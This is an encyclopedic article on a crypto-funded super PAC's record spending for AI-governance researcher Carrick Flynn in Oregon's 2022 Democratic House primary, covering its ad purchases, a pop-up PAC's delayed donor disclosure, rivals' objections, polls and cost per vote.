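# Protect Our Future PAC's spending on Carrick Flynn in the 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district

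## Who Carrick Flynn was and why the PAC backed him

In the first months of 2022, Protect Our Future, a political committee funded mostly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent about $10.5 million supporting Carrick Flynn in the Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th congressional district. It spent about $0.9 million more attacking his main rival, the state representative Andrea Salinas. Flynn was a 35-year-old former researcher on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) who had never run for office. He lost to Salinas on 17 May by 26,101 votes to 13,052.

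### A new seat and nine candidates

Population growth recorded in the 2020 census gave Oregon a sixth seat in the US House. The new district ran from Portland's southwestern suburbs south past Salem, the state capital, and west to the Coast Range. It had no incumbent, and nine Democrats entered the primary. Salinas and Teresa Alonso Leon were state legislators, and Loretta Smith was a former Multnomah County commissioner. The others included a physician, an Intel engineer and a cryptocurrency investor.

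Oregon holds no runoff in party primaries, so the candidate with the most votes becomes the nominee even without a majority. An even split among the nine candidates would have given each about 11%. Salinas won with 36.8% of about 71,000 votes, including write-ins, according to Ballotpedia's *Carrick Flynn*. A newcomer could therefore hope to win with well under half the vote, provided enough voters learned his name.

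### Flynn's career

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a timber town near the new district. According to the biography he gave Ballotpedia, a flood destroyed his family's house and left them homeless, and he did not expect to go to college until the Ford Family Foundation awarded him a full scholarship to the University of Oregon. He graduated in 2008 with a degree in economics and international studies and finished Yale Law School in 2011.

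He then worked abroad instead of joining a law firm. His staff biography at CSET, his last research employer, *Carrick Flynn*, lists public interest work in Kenya, Liberia, Timor-Leste, India, Malaysia and Ethiopia. Flynn told the Portland newspaper Willamette Week (*Carrick Flynn Says He’s No Instrument of Crypto Cash*, 2022) that he had lived on $8,000 in 2015, when his Yale classmates were making over a million.

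Around that time he moved to Oxford to join the Future of Humanity Institute, a multidisciplinary research group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005, according to its *FHI Final Report*. Flynn helped start a program there that became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. AI governance is the study of the policies and institutions that should guide how AI is developed and used.

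Flynn told Ballotpedia that he had co-founded GovAI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Brookings' *Carrick Flynn* both give his title there as founding assistant director, and the University of Oxford's *Showing articles associated with Allan Dafoe* names Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, as the program's director. These accounts are compatible, since Flynn was there at the start in a post below director. Some supporters also credited him with co-founding CSET, where he went next, but CSET lists him only as a research fellow working on AI policy and on national security and technology law.

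Flynn moved back to Oregon when the pandemic began in 2020, settled in McMinnville, and announced his candidacy on 1 February 2022. Records showed he had seldom voted in the state, which opponents later used against him.

### What he argued about AI

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) is the broadest and most speculative of his papers. It is about what good policy would look like if machines far more intelligent than humans arrived this century. The three wrote the first version in 2016 and assumed such machines would arrive, without arguing that this was likely.

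They asked how the prospect of such machines should change a person's existing views, whatever those were, rather than choosing an ethical theory and deriving policies from it. They called this a "vector field" approach. For example, someone who now gives economic equality a weight *X* should perhaps give it a different weight, *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*), in the special circumstances *Y* that superintelligence would bring. They argued that on several questions *f* shifts people with very different starting points in some regular way, which it must do for the method to be useful.

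Safety was one of these. They thought the risk of AI causing destruction, up to human extinction, was plausibly not very small, so they wanted any policy to direct much more careful work to controlling AI. They worried that developers racing to be first would skimp on safety research and refuse to delay for testing. If a failure of global coordination threatened catastrophe, they wanted someone to be able to stabilize the situation in time. The measures they listed for this were drastic, such as intensive worldwide surveillance or a single decision-making authority at the top of the world order.

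Their argument for sharing the gains started from the same risk. Everyone alive would bear it, including people who had never heard of AI, so fairness would entitle everyone to part of the benefit. They also calculated that sharing would be cheap. If world output grew 50 to 75 times, 5% of it would be enough to pay every person $40,000 a year.

In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed sharing the gains from AI by having firms promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, meaning profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Like Bostrom and colleagues, they argued for asking early because most parties stand to gain from an insurance-like agreement to redistribute some of the winnings while nobody knows who will build advanced AI.

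At CSET, Flynn worked on subjects closer to ordinary politics. The work CSET lists for him includes an argument for narrow export controls, coordinated with allies, on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The controls were meant to deny the Chinese government tools of repression and keep China dependent on democracies for the best chips, while leaving most trade alone. This research was clearly useful for a campaign in Oregon, where Intel is a large employer, and a version of it appeared in his platform.

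### Who was behind Protect Our Future

Flynn and Bankman-Fried both belonged to the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find, using evidence and reasoning, the ways of doing the most good with given money or time. The Economist's *America’s costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* gives the example of a donor who passes over the local soup kitchen because the same money could save hundreds of children in Bangladeshi slums. Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, described himself as "earning to give". Many in the movement also accepted longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future, partly by preventing catastrophes, is a key moral priority. They especially fear catastrophes from advanced AI and from natural or engineered pandemics, and Flynn had worked on both risks.

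Protect Our Future was a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report money it spends for or against a candidate, called independent expenditures, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects campaign finance reports and handles complaints about them. Direct contributions to a candidate's own campaign were limited in 2022 to $2,900 per person per election. In one of the PAC's advertisements, a local mayor praises Flynn while Flynn smiles in silence. Willamette Week's *How Oregon’s New Congressional District Could Become a Colony* (2022) explained that federal law did not let him speak in it.

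Bankman-Fried told Theodore Schleifer of the news site Puck that he decided to start the PAC early in 2022, after conversations with his brother Gabe and his political adviser Michael Sadowsky, who became its president. Bankman-Fried put in $9 million in February and $4 million in March. By 30 June the PAC had raised $28 million, including about $23 million from Bankman-Fried and $1 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

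Gabe Bankman-Fried ran a separate advocacy group, Guarding Against Pandemics, with his brother as a major funder. It endorsed Flynn too.

### The case for backing Flynn

Bankman-Fried and Andrew Snyder-Beattie both set out the reasoning in some detail. Bankman-Fried did so when he talked to Schleifer the night before the vote. Snyder-Beattie, who led biosecurity grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA causes, published an appeal to effective altruists in February titled "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". He wrote in a personal capacity and said that Flynn was a close friend. VanderHart (2022) reported for Oregon Public Broadcasting, in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, that Snyder-Beattie had also been Flynn's boss at Oxford.

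By then, COVID-19 had killed almost 900,000 Americans, and the Biden administration had drawn up a $65 billion plan to prevent future pandemics, but Congress had funded almost none of it. Snyder-Beattie and Bankman-Fried both attributed this to neglect rather than organized opposition. Snyder-Beattie wrote that members of Congress did not object to the plan, but none had made it a core issue. Bankman-Fried told Schleifer that "the default for everything is inaction". He and Gabe had lobbied for $30 billion of pandemic spending in 2021 and fallen far short. They then tried a ballot initiative in California and sought to elect a few members of Congress who would make pandemics their top priority.

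If Congress was not funding pandemic prevention because no member cared enough about it, electing one who did might change that. Flynn seemed to be such a candidate. He had studied pandemics since 2015 and had helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal. He told VanderHart that Congress's failure to fund it was a key reason he was running. Schleifer judged that none of the 20 candidates the PAC endorsed fitted its purpose better than Flynn.

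Snyder-Beattie conceded that a junior member could change little at first. But he argued that if electing Flynn gave even a 1-in-500 chance of eventually passing something like the $65 billion plan, that would amount to $130 million in expected pandemic spending. He used the 1-in-500 figure to illustrate how small the chance could be and still matter, and did not derive it from any record of what individual members have achieved.

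Bankman-Fried had said on a podcast that "the amounts spent in primaries are small," and he thought a donor with an opinion could have an impact there. Snyder-Beattie made a similar argument for direct contributions. He estimated that $1 million would free Flynn from at least 250 hours of fundraising calls, and that those hours would raise his chance of winning by more than 2 percentage points. At that rate, a certain win would cost $50 million. He concluded that readers should donate if they believed a win would do more good than $50 million of donations. He found that easy to believe because Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the year before.

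The last comparison is weak, because a single representative influences only a sliver of what Congress spends. Snyder-Beattie's own figures for pandemics are a closer test, but they are inconclusive. He allowed in a footnote that, because of diminishing returns, the expected $130 million might be worth as little as $13 million in ordinary biosecurity funding. Pandemic funding alone therefore exceeds the $50 million threshold only if the discount is fairly mild, though he also expected Flynn to do other good in Congress.

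His calculation also covered only the campaign's first million dollars, which would buy the candidate's time, and not the effect of a super PAC's tenth million in advertising. Readers of the appeal put Flynn's starting chance of winning anywhere from about 5% to 50%. The doubters pointed to rivals with local reputations and endorsements. One recalled Cenk Uygur, the founder of a popular online news show, who moved to a California district to run in 2020, spent $1.7 million and took around 6% of the vote.

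Bankman-Fried gave his account late, and he had other interests in Washington. Monahan (2022), in *Cryptocurrency Billionaire's Political Action Committee Spends Early and Big*, noted reports that he was seeking to influence federal regulation of cryptocurrency, and rivals suspected that this was the real motive. The lobbying for pandemic money began before Flynn was a candidate, which is good evidence that the stated motive was at least sincere, but it does not rule out a second motive.

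### Pandemics in front, AI in the background

AI hardly appears in these explanations of the support for Flynn. Snyder-Beattie mentioned Flynn's part in setting up GovAI as background, but based his whole case on pandemics. Bankman-Fried talked to Schleifer about pandemics. When Willamette Week asked what might have drawn Bankman-Fried to Flynn, the campaign pointed to Flynn's interest in disaster relief, not his career in AI, as the paper recalled in *Independent Expenditures for Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Approach $6 Million* (2022).

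The platform Flynn sent to Ballotpedia on 2 February, the day after he launched his campaign, had no plank on AI. Economic growth came first, then jobs, with a promise that Oregon would make "the most sophisticated pieces of technology in the world". Fixing Congress was third and preventing pandemics fourth, ahead of green energy, abortion rights and equality. VanderHart found pandemics similarly far down the campaign's website. Donors outside the district, meanwhile, were reading about biosecurity.

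AI probably mattered more to how these donors came to know Flynn. He had spent years at Oxford among people who worried about both AI and pandemics, some of whom were now giving away large sums. Some of them may have privately hoped for a congressman who understood AI, but that was not their stated reason for backing him.

### No meeting between the two men

Both camps said Flynn and Bankman-Fried had never met. Flynn's campaign manager, Avital Balwit, told Monahan so in February. Flynn told Willamette Week that he had never been in contact with Bankman-Fried, and Schleifer reported after talking to Bankman-Fried that Bankman-Fried had "never even met the guy". Flynn said in The Hill's *Mystery candidate shakes up Oregon House contest* that the outside support had surprised him as much as anyone.

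Flynn's and Bankman-Fried's circles overlapped. Flynn's wife worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2017 and 2018, when Bankman-Fried briefly worked there too, though she was in Britain and he was in the United States. Sadowsky, the PAC's president, donated to Flynn's campaign. Flynn had also known Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe since at least 2019. When asked whether he and Gabe had discussed a run for Congress, Flynn said he had "talked to basically everyone before this started". These ties didn't break the law by themselves, because the ban covers coordination over spending.

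## What the money bought, February to May 2022

Protect Our Future could not plan its spending with Flynn, so it in effect ran a second, much larger campaign alongside his. The PAC spent $10,452,690 supporting him. His own campaign spent $1.15 million, according to ProPublica's *Oregon’s 6th District House Race*.

Super PACs must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within a day or two, giving the payee, purpose, amount and candidate. The news organization ProPublica lists this PAC's reports in *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures*. The totals below group the spending in support of Flynn by purpose.

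| Purchase | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | $5.84 million | 56% |
| Digital advertising | $2.68 million | 26% |
| Direct mail | $0.87 million | 8% |
| Radio advertising | $0.46 million | 4% |
| Ad production | $0.44 million | 4% |
| Phone calls | $0.11 million | 1% |
| Yard signs and walk cards (leaflets for canvassers) | $0.05 million | under 1% |
| Total | $10.45 million | |

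ProPublica's entries for Flynn seem reliable. In a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2022) filed on 23 March, Protect Our Future PAC mistakenly listed $41,573 of ad production under Flynn's name. Its next report (2022), filed a day later, has a running total for Flynn that is lower by exactly that amount. ProPublica lists the $41,573 under Lucy McBath, a Georgia congresswoman the PAC also backed, and its entries for Flynn up to that point match the corrected total.

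### Twelve weeks of advertising

The first ads went out on 22 February, three weeks after Flynn announced his candidacy and twelve weeks before the vote. The PAC spent $1.37 million on him in the last week of February, $3.42 million in March, $3.78 million in April and $1.88 million in the first half of May.

The PAC at first bought about half a million dollars of television every two weeks. Monahan (2022), in *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat*, calculated that at this pace it would spend more than $3.5 million on television by primary day. The PAC spent two-thirds more than that, because it bought much more near the end. Between 19 April and 3 May it bought $3.4 million of television, including its largest single purchase of the campaign, $1.32 million on 3 May. From 21 March to 10 May it also made 15 payments of more than $50,000 each for direct mail, or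 about two a week.

Salinas could not match this. In an NPR story published six days before the vote (*Bitter feuds and crypto ties*, Michigan Public, 2022), she said Flynn had been advertising for about 12 weeks and she had been on the air for about three.

### What the ads told voters

According to Monahan, the first ads introduced Flynn as someone who grew up poor, was ready to serve and would protect Medicare and Social Security. The tagline was "Progress. Not Politics". The ad in which a mayor praised him while he smiled silently also focused more on Flynn than on policy.

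Monahan's description of the ads doesn't mention AI or pandemics, although preventing pandemics was the PAC's stated reason for backing Flynn. Flynn's own campaign biography, *Meet Carrick* (2022), however, mentioned both his AI governance work at Oxford and his advice to the government on preventing pandemics.

Monahan suggested that the ads might be misdirection, given Bankman-Fried's interest in cryptocurrency policy. A simpler explanation is that the PAC was promoting an unknown candidate to Democratic primary voters, and that a poor childhood and Medicare were safer subjects than engineered viruses. Richard Clucas, a political scientist at Portland State University, told NPR that "Money doesn't buy victory, but it can buy name recognition." But Monahan was describing only the opening ads. The PAC paid for production on 15 dates, and some later ads may have dealt with pandemics.

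### The attack on Salinas

Six days before the primary, the PAC shifted from supporting Flynn to attacking Salinas. From 11 to 14 May it spent $935,705 against her: $514,550 on television, $246,429 on digital ads, $100,494 on two mailings, $59,233 on production and $15,000 on radio. Its only new purchase in support of Flynn then was $4,662 of phone calls, though the television ads it had paid for on 3 May may still have been running. Oregon votes by mail, so some people had probably returned their ballots before they saw the attacks.

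The spending against Salinas was the first time the PAC had opposed anyone in the six races it had entered, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022). ProPublica's listing shows no spending against any other candidate up to mid-August. The PAC probably opposed Salinas because she had become the main threat to Flynn. The week before, her campaign had released a poll that put her ahead of him, though within the margin of error, and BOLD PAC, the political arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, was spending about $1 million to support her.

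A Facebook version of the ad called Salinas "a lobbyist for a corporation accused of driving up drug prices." A slide in a video version read "Andrea Salinas — Drug Company Lobbyist". Her campaign manager, Shannon Geison, replied that Salinas had "never advocated on behalf of any pharmaceutical companies" and had passed legislation to lower drug prices.

The makers of the video cited four sources, and one reader on an effective altruism forum looked them up:

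- One reported that Salinas had worked for the chemical manufacturers' trade association for a year in the 1990s.
- The source for the "Drug Company Lobbyist" slide described her as a lobbyist for public employee unions and other left-leaning groups around 2013 and 2014.
- Another reported that insurers' drug costs had risen 23% from 2013 to 2014, and did not mention her.
- The last was a list of donors to her campaigns.

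None of these supports the slide. Something like the Facebook wording does have a basis elsewhere. In 2014 Salinas had 11 lobbying clients, including Express Scripts, which gave her campaign $250 in 2018. Express Scripts manages prescription drug benefits for insurers and employers and does not develop medicines. Critics have accused companies of this kind of driving up prices, so the Facebook version was arguably accurate, if very selective. Most people would take "drug company lobbyist" to mean a lobbyist for a drugmaker. Geison's denial was true of drugmakers but left out Express Scripts.

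The reader judged the ad very misleading, and that seems right for the video. The PAC does not appear to have defended the ad's claims in public. Its spokesman told NPR that the PAC saw Flynn as a champion of avoiding more pandemic failures, which is unrelated to Salinas's record.

### Justice Unites Us

Protect Our Future also paid for canvassing through another group, without voters knowing. Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that said it wanted to mobilize Asian American and Pacific Islander voters, reported spending $846,581 on canvassing for Flynn in early April. Flynn, who is white, was the only candidate it supported. In a statement that his campaign passed on, the group said he would be the ally those voters deserved. OPB (2022) pointed out that the $846,581 was more than Salinas had raised since entering the race the year before.

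Voters could see the spending at once but not who had paid for it. Super PACs report their independent expenditures within days, but they name their donors only in periodic reports, and Justice Unites Us timed its activity so that the first report naming its donor came after the vote:

1. It registered on 22 March and reported no money raised or spent in the first quarter, which ended on 31 March.
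2. On 1 April, the first day of the new quarter, it received $896,581.
3. On 15 April, after filing its empty first-quarter report, it told the FEC that it was switching to a monthly schedule. MacKenzie, in *Congress 6*, a column on the conservative site Oregon Catalyst, quoted the notice, which gave the next due date as 20 May.
4. The primary took place on 17 May.

The switch to monthly filing in step 3 let Justice Unites Us skip the report that quarterly filers must submit shortly before a primary in which they spend money. If it had stayed on the quarterly schedule, it would have had to name its donor about 12 days before the vote.

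Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022), filed on the evening of 20 May, listed its donor as Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy group in Washington. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn*, Protect Our Care told the newspaper that it knew nothing about the donation. After the newspaper contacted Justice Unites Us, the PAC filed an amended report on 24 May with Protect Our Future as its only donor and called the first version a "typo".

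Protect Our Future appears to have given the money to pay for the canvassing, since the donation was exactly $50,000 more than the canvassing cost. Most of the extra $50,000 went to consultants, and a little went to legal fees, software and compliance. Whoever set the amount on 1 April presumably already knew the price of the canvassing, which began a few days later.

MacKenzie wrote in *Crypto Corruption* that it was unclear why Bankman-Fried would do this, since everyone already knew he was behind Protect Our Future. Willamette Week's explanation was that it let him avoid questions about how broad Flynn's support was. Unlike the additional $847,000 from the same donor, support from an independent group of Asian American organizers would have been some evidence that people outside Bankman-Fried's circle wanted Flynn in Congress.

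Super PACs like this, which appear shortly before an election and reveal their donors after it, are called pop-up PACs. The Intercept (2026) found groups still exploiting the disclosure deadlines. HuffPost reported that two Democratic congressmen, Jason Crow and Chris Deluzio, have proposed making PACs disclose within 48 hours any donation of more than $1,000 received in the last 20 days before an election. That rule would not have applied to the donation to Justice Unites Us, which arrived 46 days before the primary.

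### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the spending on Flynn range from about $10 million to more than $13 million. Most of the difference comes from which groups each figure covers and whether it includes spending against Salinas.

| Spending counted | Running total |
|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, supporting Flynn | $10.45 million |
| Adding Protect Our Future, opposing Salinas | $11.39 million |
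| Adding Justice Unites Us, canvassing for Flynn | $12.23 million |
| Adding House Majority PAC, supporting Flynn | $13.17 million |

Willamette Week's figure of $11.4 million spent "on Flynn's behalf" therefore combines the PAC's supportive spending with its attack spending. The best figure for Protect Our Future's spending on the race is about $12.2 million, because it includes the canvassing. The last row also includes about $0.9 million from House Majority PAC, a group close to the House Democratic leadership. Bankman-Fried had given that group $6 million, but it had many other donors, so its spending on Flynn can't be attributed to him alone.

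Some early reports combined different groups' spending. On 6 April Willamette Week reported that Protect Our Future itself had spent $5.8 million, including $847,000 on door-knockers. The PAC's own entries total only about $4.9 million by then, and none is for door-knocking. The paper had evidently counted the purchase by Justice Unites Us as Protect Our Future's. This contradicted the filings available in April, but the money did turn out to have come from Protect Our Future.

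AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, counted $19 million in spending on the whole primary, far more than any of these totals. Protect Our Future spent $11 million of that.

### How unusual the spending was

The PAC spent far more on Flynn than on any other candidate. By mid-August it had made $24.2 million of independent expenditures across the country, 43% of it in support of Flynn. Including the attack on Salinas raises the share to 47%, so ProPublica's page is not quite right to describe it as "most of its money". The second-largest amount, about $1.9 million, went to McBath and was less than a fifth of the amount for Flynn. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac* puts the PAC's spending of every kind at $28.2 million by the end of 2022.

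Willamette Week reported that the $11.4 million was the most a single PAC had ever spent for a candidate in a House primary. The record stood until June 2024, when United Democracy Project, the super PAC of the pro-Israel group AIPAC, passed $14.5 million in spending on George Latimer's primary challenge to Representative Jamaal Bowman in New York. *No Group Has Ever Spent as Much as AIPAC Has* (Shaw, 2024) found that no other group outside the parties had spent as much on any House race in FEC data going back to 2001.

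The 2026 Republican primary in which Ed Gallrein challenged Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky cost even more overall, at $37 million (WKMS, *A record-shattering $37M was spent on Kentucky’s Massie-Gallrein race*, 2026). But three super PACs split the $15.5 million of outside spending for Gallrein.

United Democracy Project, which broke Protect Our Future's record, spent about two-thirds of its New York money attacking Bowman and a little under $5 million promoting Latimer. Protect Our Future spent $10.45 million, more than 90% of its reported total in Oregon, promoting Flynn. That was more than twice what United Democracy Project spent promoting Latimer.

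## How rivals and voters responded, and what each vote cost

The other campaigns resented the advertising for Flynn but said little in public until 11 April, when they learned that House Majority PAC was also buying ads for him. That super PAC is close to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, and normally spends to help Democrats beat Republicans.

### House Majority PAC and the rivals' protest

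The purchase came to about $1 million. VanderHart (2022), in *National Democrats appear to be picking a favorite*, found broadcasters' filings showing that the ads would cover climate change and clean energy jobs. Six of Flynn's eight opponents issued a joint statement the same day: Salinas, Alonso Leon, Smith, the physician Kathleen Harder, the Intel engineer Matt West and the cryptocurrency investor Cody Reynolds. They called the decision "unprecedented and inappropriate" and asked the PAC to let Oregon's voters choose their nominee. US Senator Jeff Merkley of Oregon, who had endorsed nobody, called the decision "flat-out wrong".

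Flynn was unpopular with his rivals even before the news about House Majority PAC. Willamette Week had asked five of them whom they would vote for if they couldn't vote for themselves, and none picked Flynn (Monahan, *Candidates for Oregon's New Congressional Seat Agree on One Thing*).

House Majority PAC's involvement in the primary was certainly rare, but "unprecedented" was a slight exaggeration. The PAC had backed candidates in Democratic primaries a few times in recent years, according to the NPR story on Michigan Public. Salinas told Axios that the chance to seek the PAC's support "was not something made widely available" (*Pelosi PAC blasted for meddling in Oregon primary*).

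BOLD PAC, the Hispanic Caucus's political arm, had endorsed Salinas early in the race for a district where about a fifth of residents were Latino. Its leaders accused House Majority PAC of propping up her opponent when Democrats needed to take Latino candidates seriously. By 11 May, BOLD PAC had spent nearly $1 million on Salinas. Most of that money was probably spent after House Majority PAC backed Flynn, because news reports in mid-April mentioned BOLD PAC's endorsement but no large purchase of ads. Some of the spending may have been a response to House Majority PAC, but BOLD PAC might have paid for ads anyway, given its early endorsement.

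House Majority PAC said it would do "whatever it takes" to win a Democratic majority and that supporting Flynn was part of that effort. It never explained why he would be a stronger nominee than Salinas. HuffPost pointed out that Joe Biden would have won the new district by 13 percentage points in 2020, so the seat seemed safe for Democrats. Salinas won it in November by only 2.4 points, but that doesn't show that Flynn, a first-time candidate with few local ties, would have done better.

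### The $6 million gift

West's campaign manager, Robin Logsdon, speculated in April "that promises have been made" between Bankman-Fried's people and House Majority PAC. Outsiders could not check this because the PAC's report for April was not due until 20 May, three days after the primary.

The report showed that Bankman-Fried gave House Majority PAC $6 million on 4 April, a week before the PAC's support for Flynn became public. This was most of the $9.8 million the PAC raised that month, according to Monahan (2022), *Nancy Pelosi's House Majority PAC Received $6 Million From Crypto Billionaire*. Bloomberg reported the gift first but did not connect it to Flynn.

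The claim that Bankman-Fried's gift bought House Majority PAC's support for Flynn is an inference. Daily Kos, a progressive site, made the most forceful argument for it, saying that the PAC had broken with a decade of practice days after receiving the money and had given a reason that no one believed. The PAC had also angered a longstanding donor, BOLD PAC, which had given it more than $6 million since 2012, roughly what Bankman-Fried gave in one day.

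Daily Kos also saw a problem with this theory, since Bankman-Fried could have bought the same amount of advertising for a sixth of the money by giving another $1 million to Protect Our Future. It suggested that he may have wanted to prove he could make a major arm of the party do what he wanted. A more ordinary explanation is that he was already a large Democratic donor, having given $5.2 million to support Biden in 2020, and wanted to help the party keep the House. In that case, House Majority PAC could have backed Flynn to please him without anyone agreeing to a trade.

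The second explanation fits the size of the gift better, and the timing makes it hard to believe that the money had no influence. When Willamette Week asked whether House Majority PAC had communicated with Bankman-Fried, the PAC did not answer directly and said it was endorsing the strongest candidate (*The 6th District Food Chain*, 2022).

### West's complaint to the FEC

In March, West had already filed an FEC complaint alleging that Flynn's campaign had illegally coordinated with Protect Our Future. Willamette Week's *Congressional Campaign Alleges Super PAC and Democratic Candidate for Oregon's New Seat* (2022) described the campaign website's link to a page of photos and videos, which were available to anyone who wanted to make an ad for Flynn.

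Campaigns often post such material because it lets a super PAC get footage of the candidate without speaking to the campaign. According to VanderHart, West alleged that the dates of the PAC's ads showed it had received special access to the footage. That allegation depended on when the page went up, because the PAC's editors would not have required special access if the footage was online by the time they needed it.

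Flynn's campaign spokesman, Christian Sinderman, denied the charge, telling NPR that "there's no collusion" and calling the story a fabrication by opponents. The PAC's spokesman also rejected the charge. The FEC keeps complaints confidential while it considers them and usually takes many months, so voters had no ruling to consider. The complaint didn't slow the PAC, which made more than $9 million of its purchases in the race after the end of February.

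### What opponents said about Flynn

Flynn had registered to vote in Oregon at 18 but voted there only twice, in 2008 and 2016. He had lived in the district for about two years. By the end of March his campaign had raised $830,000, the vast majority of it from other states. Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022) counted ten listed donors in Oregon. He may have had other, smaller donors there, because campaigns don't have to list people who give $200 or less. Salinas got about 80% of her listed donations from within the state.

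Flynn reported earning $44,347.50 in the previous year as a consultant to Open Philanthropy, which employed Snyder-Beattie, one of the people who wanted him in Congress.

Jon Isaacs, a campaign strategist who had donated to Salinas, told Willamette Week that "Carrick Flynn could be anyone" and that he had "no campaign of his own". That was unfair to the people who worked on Flynn's campaign, but the campaign was small until late in the race. The filings in ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon* show that it had spent about $338,000 by 27 April, less than three weeks before the vote. Protect Our Future had spent more than 20 times as much by then. The campaign still had $573,000 in the bank.

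Flynn hurt himself most with his remarks about the environment. He complained that protecting the northern spotted owl had wrecked his hometown's economy, and he expressed sympathy for Timber Unity, a group that had helped block climate legislation in Oregon. Several environmental groups rebuked him in a joint statement. Sinderman said Flynn had misspoken.

Flynn probably lost some outside support because of the remarks as well. The National Wildlife Federation Action Fund, which had not made an independent expenditure for a candidate since 2014, had prepared about $200,000 of ads for him. It dropped them in the days after the remarks. The fund wouldn't say why, but local environmental groups had lobbied it to stop.

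Reynolds told NPR that if Flynn won, "democracy is dead". Reynolds had put $2.7 million into his own campaign from a fortune he said he had made in cryptocurrency, and West owned between $1 million and $5 million in cryptocurrency. Their objection was therefore to one outsider choosing a congressman rather than to cryptocurrency money. Flynn laughed off the criticism. When someone made a poster of him as the Manchurian Candidate, controlled by Bankman-Fried, he said he would print it and put it on his wall.

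Salinas had weaknesses too. She had chaired the state House committee that redrew the congressional map, then ran in the new district without living in it. Paul Evans, a fellow Democratic legislator, said he would not have run in her position. Salinas replied that she had not personally drawn the lines.

Salinas's past as a lobbyist also worried at least one strategist for a Latino group, who was considering endorsing Alonso Leon. Geison, Salinas's campaign manager, told HuffPost in April that her old firm had mistakenly put her name on some client lists and that she had never advocated for Express Scripts. If that is true, even the milder version of Protect Our Future's later attack on her was wrong, because it relied on that listing.

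### From the first poll to the result

Two rival campaigns released polls that show how the race changed. West's campaign had GQR survey 400 likely voters from 21 to 25 March, and Salinas's had Public Policy Polling survey 591 on 2 and 3 May.

| | Poll for West, March | Poll for Salinas, May | Result, 17 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas | 6% | 18% | 37.0% |
| Flynn | 18% | 14% | 18.5% |
| Reynolds | 6% | 9% or less | 11.3% |
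| West | 6% | 9% or less | 8.0% |
| Undecided | 37% | at least 23% | |

The percentages are based only on votes for the nine listed candidates, so Salinas's share is slightly higher than the 36.8% she received when write-ins are included. Smith came fourth with 10.0%.

Campaigns tend to publish polls that suit them, and these two have margins of error of 4 or 5 points. The summary of the March poll also contains an error, since its figures add up to 111%, including 38% for the remaining candidates. Small differences between the two polls therefore mean little, but the difference in how Flynn's and Salinas's support changed is too large to dismiss. His share was about the same on primary day as in March, while hers was six times as large.

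Protect Our Future spent $5.7 million supporting Flynn after 1 April, more than half its total, with no visible gain. He might have lost ground without it, since his rivals were also advertising by then. But the simplest explanation is that the early ads made him the best-known candidate, and the later ones mostly reached people who had already heard of him and were not persuaded.

### Cost per vote

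Flynn received 13,052 votes. The cost per vote depends on whose spending on his behalf is included.

| Spending counted | Running total | Per vote for Flynn |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future, supporting Flynn | $10.45 million | $801 |
| Adding Protect Our Future, opposing Salinas | $11.39 million | $873 |
| Adding Justice Unites Us | $12.23 million | $937 |
| Adding House Majority PAC | $13.17 million | $1,009 |
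| Adding Flynn's own campaign | $14.32 million | $1,097 |

The best-known figure is higher than any of these. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* put the cost at $1,217.05 per vote, based on $14 million of spending by Flynn's own campaign and the super PACs. The article came out the week after the primary, before officials had finished counting. Its figures imply that Flynn had about 11,500 votes at that point, and it placed West sixth, though he finished fifth. With the final count, $14 million is about $1,073 per vote.

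The newspaper's comparisons are still useful because it treated every candidate the same way. It put Reynolds at $367 a vote, West at $198, Salinas at $101, Harder at $80 and Smith at $41. Michael Bloomberg's 2020 presidential campaign, often cited as an example of wasted money, cost just over $500 a vote.

Outside groups spent about $1.69 million supporting Salinas, or $65 for each of her 26,101 votes. Outside spending in support of Flynn came to about $938 per vote, more than 14 times as much. That figure excludes his own campaign's spending and the ads against Salinas.

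These figures don't show what it cost to win an additional vote, because some people would have voted for Flynn without seeing an ad from Protect Our Future. But the PAC's supportive spending can't have gained him more votes than he received, so each vote it gained cost at least $801 on average. If he would otherwise have done as well as Alonso Leon, who got 4,626 votes, the PAC gained him about 8,400 votes at roughly $1,240 each. Judging by the polls, the last few million dollars probably gained far fewer votes per dollar.

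Salinas's $65 per vote doesn't mean that another $65 would have bought her another vote, because her experience and endorsements also brought her votes. She had served in the legislature and had more than 90 endorsements, including from Planned Parenthood and the Service Employees International Union. The Oregonian and Willamette Week also endorsed her.

### Why Flynn lost

Flynn's share barely moved between March and May, which suggests that the spending did not put off large numbers of his supporters. A backlash against the money, a popular explanation for his loss, could still have mattered among undecided voters. Six rivals had denounced the spending together, the local press wrote about it constantly, and Logsdon argued that spending on this scale made the election "a referendum on Carrick". More than a third of voters were undecided in March, and few of them seem to have ended up with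 Flynn.

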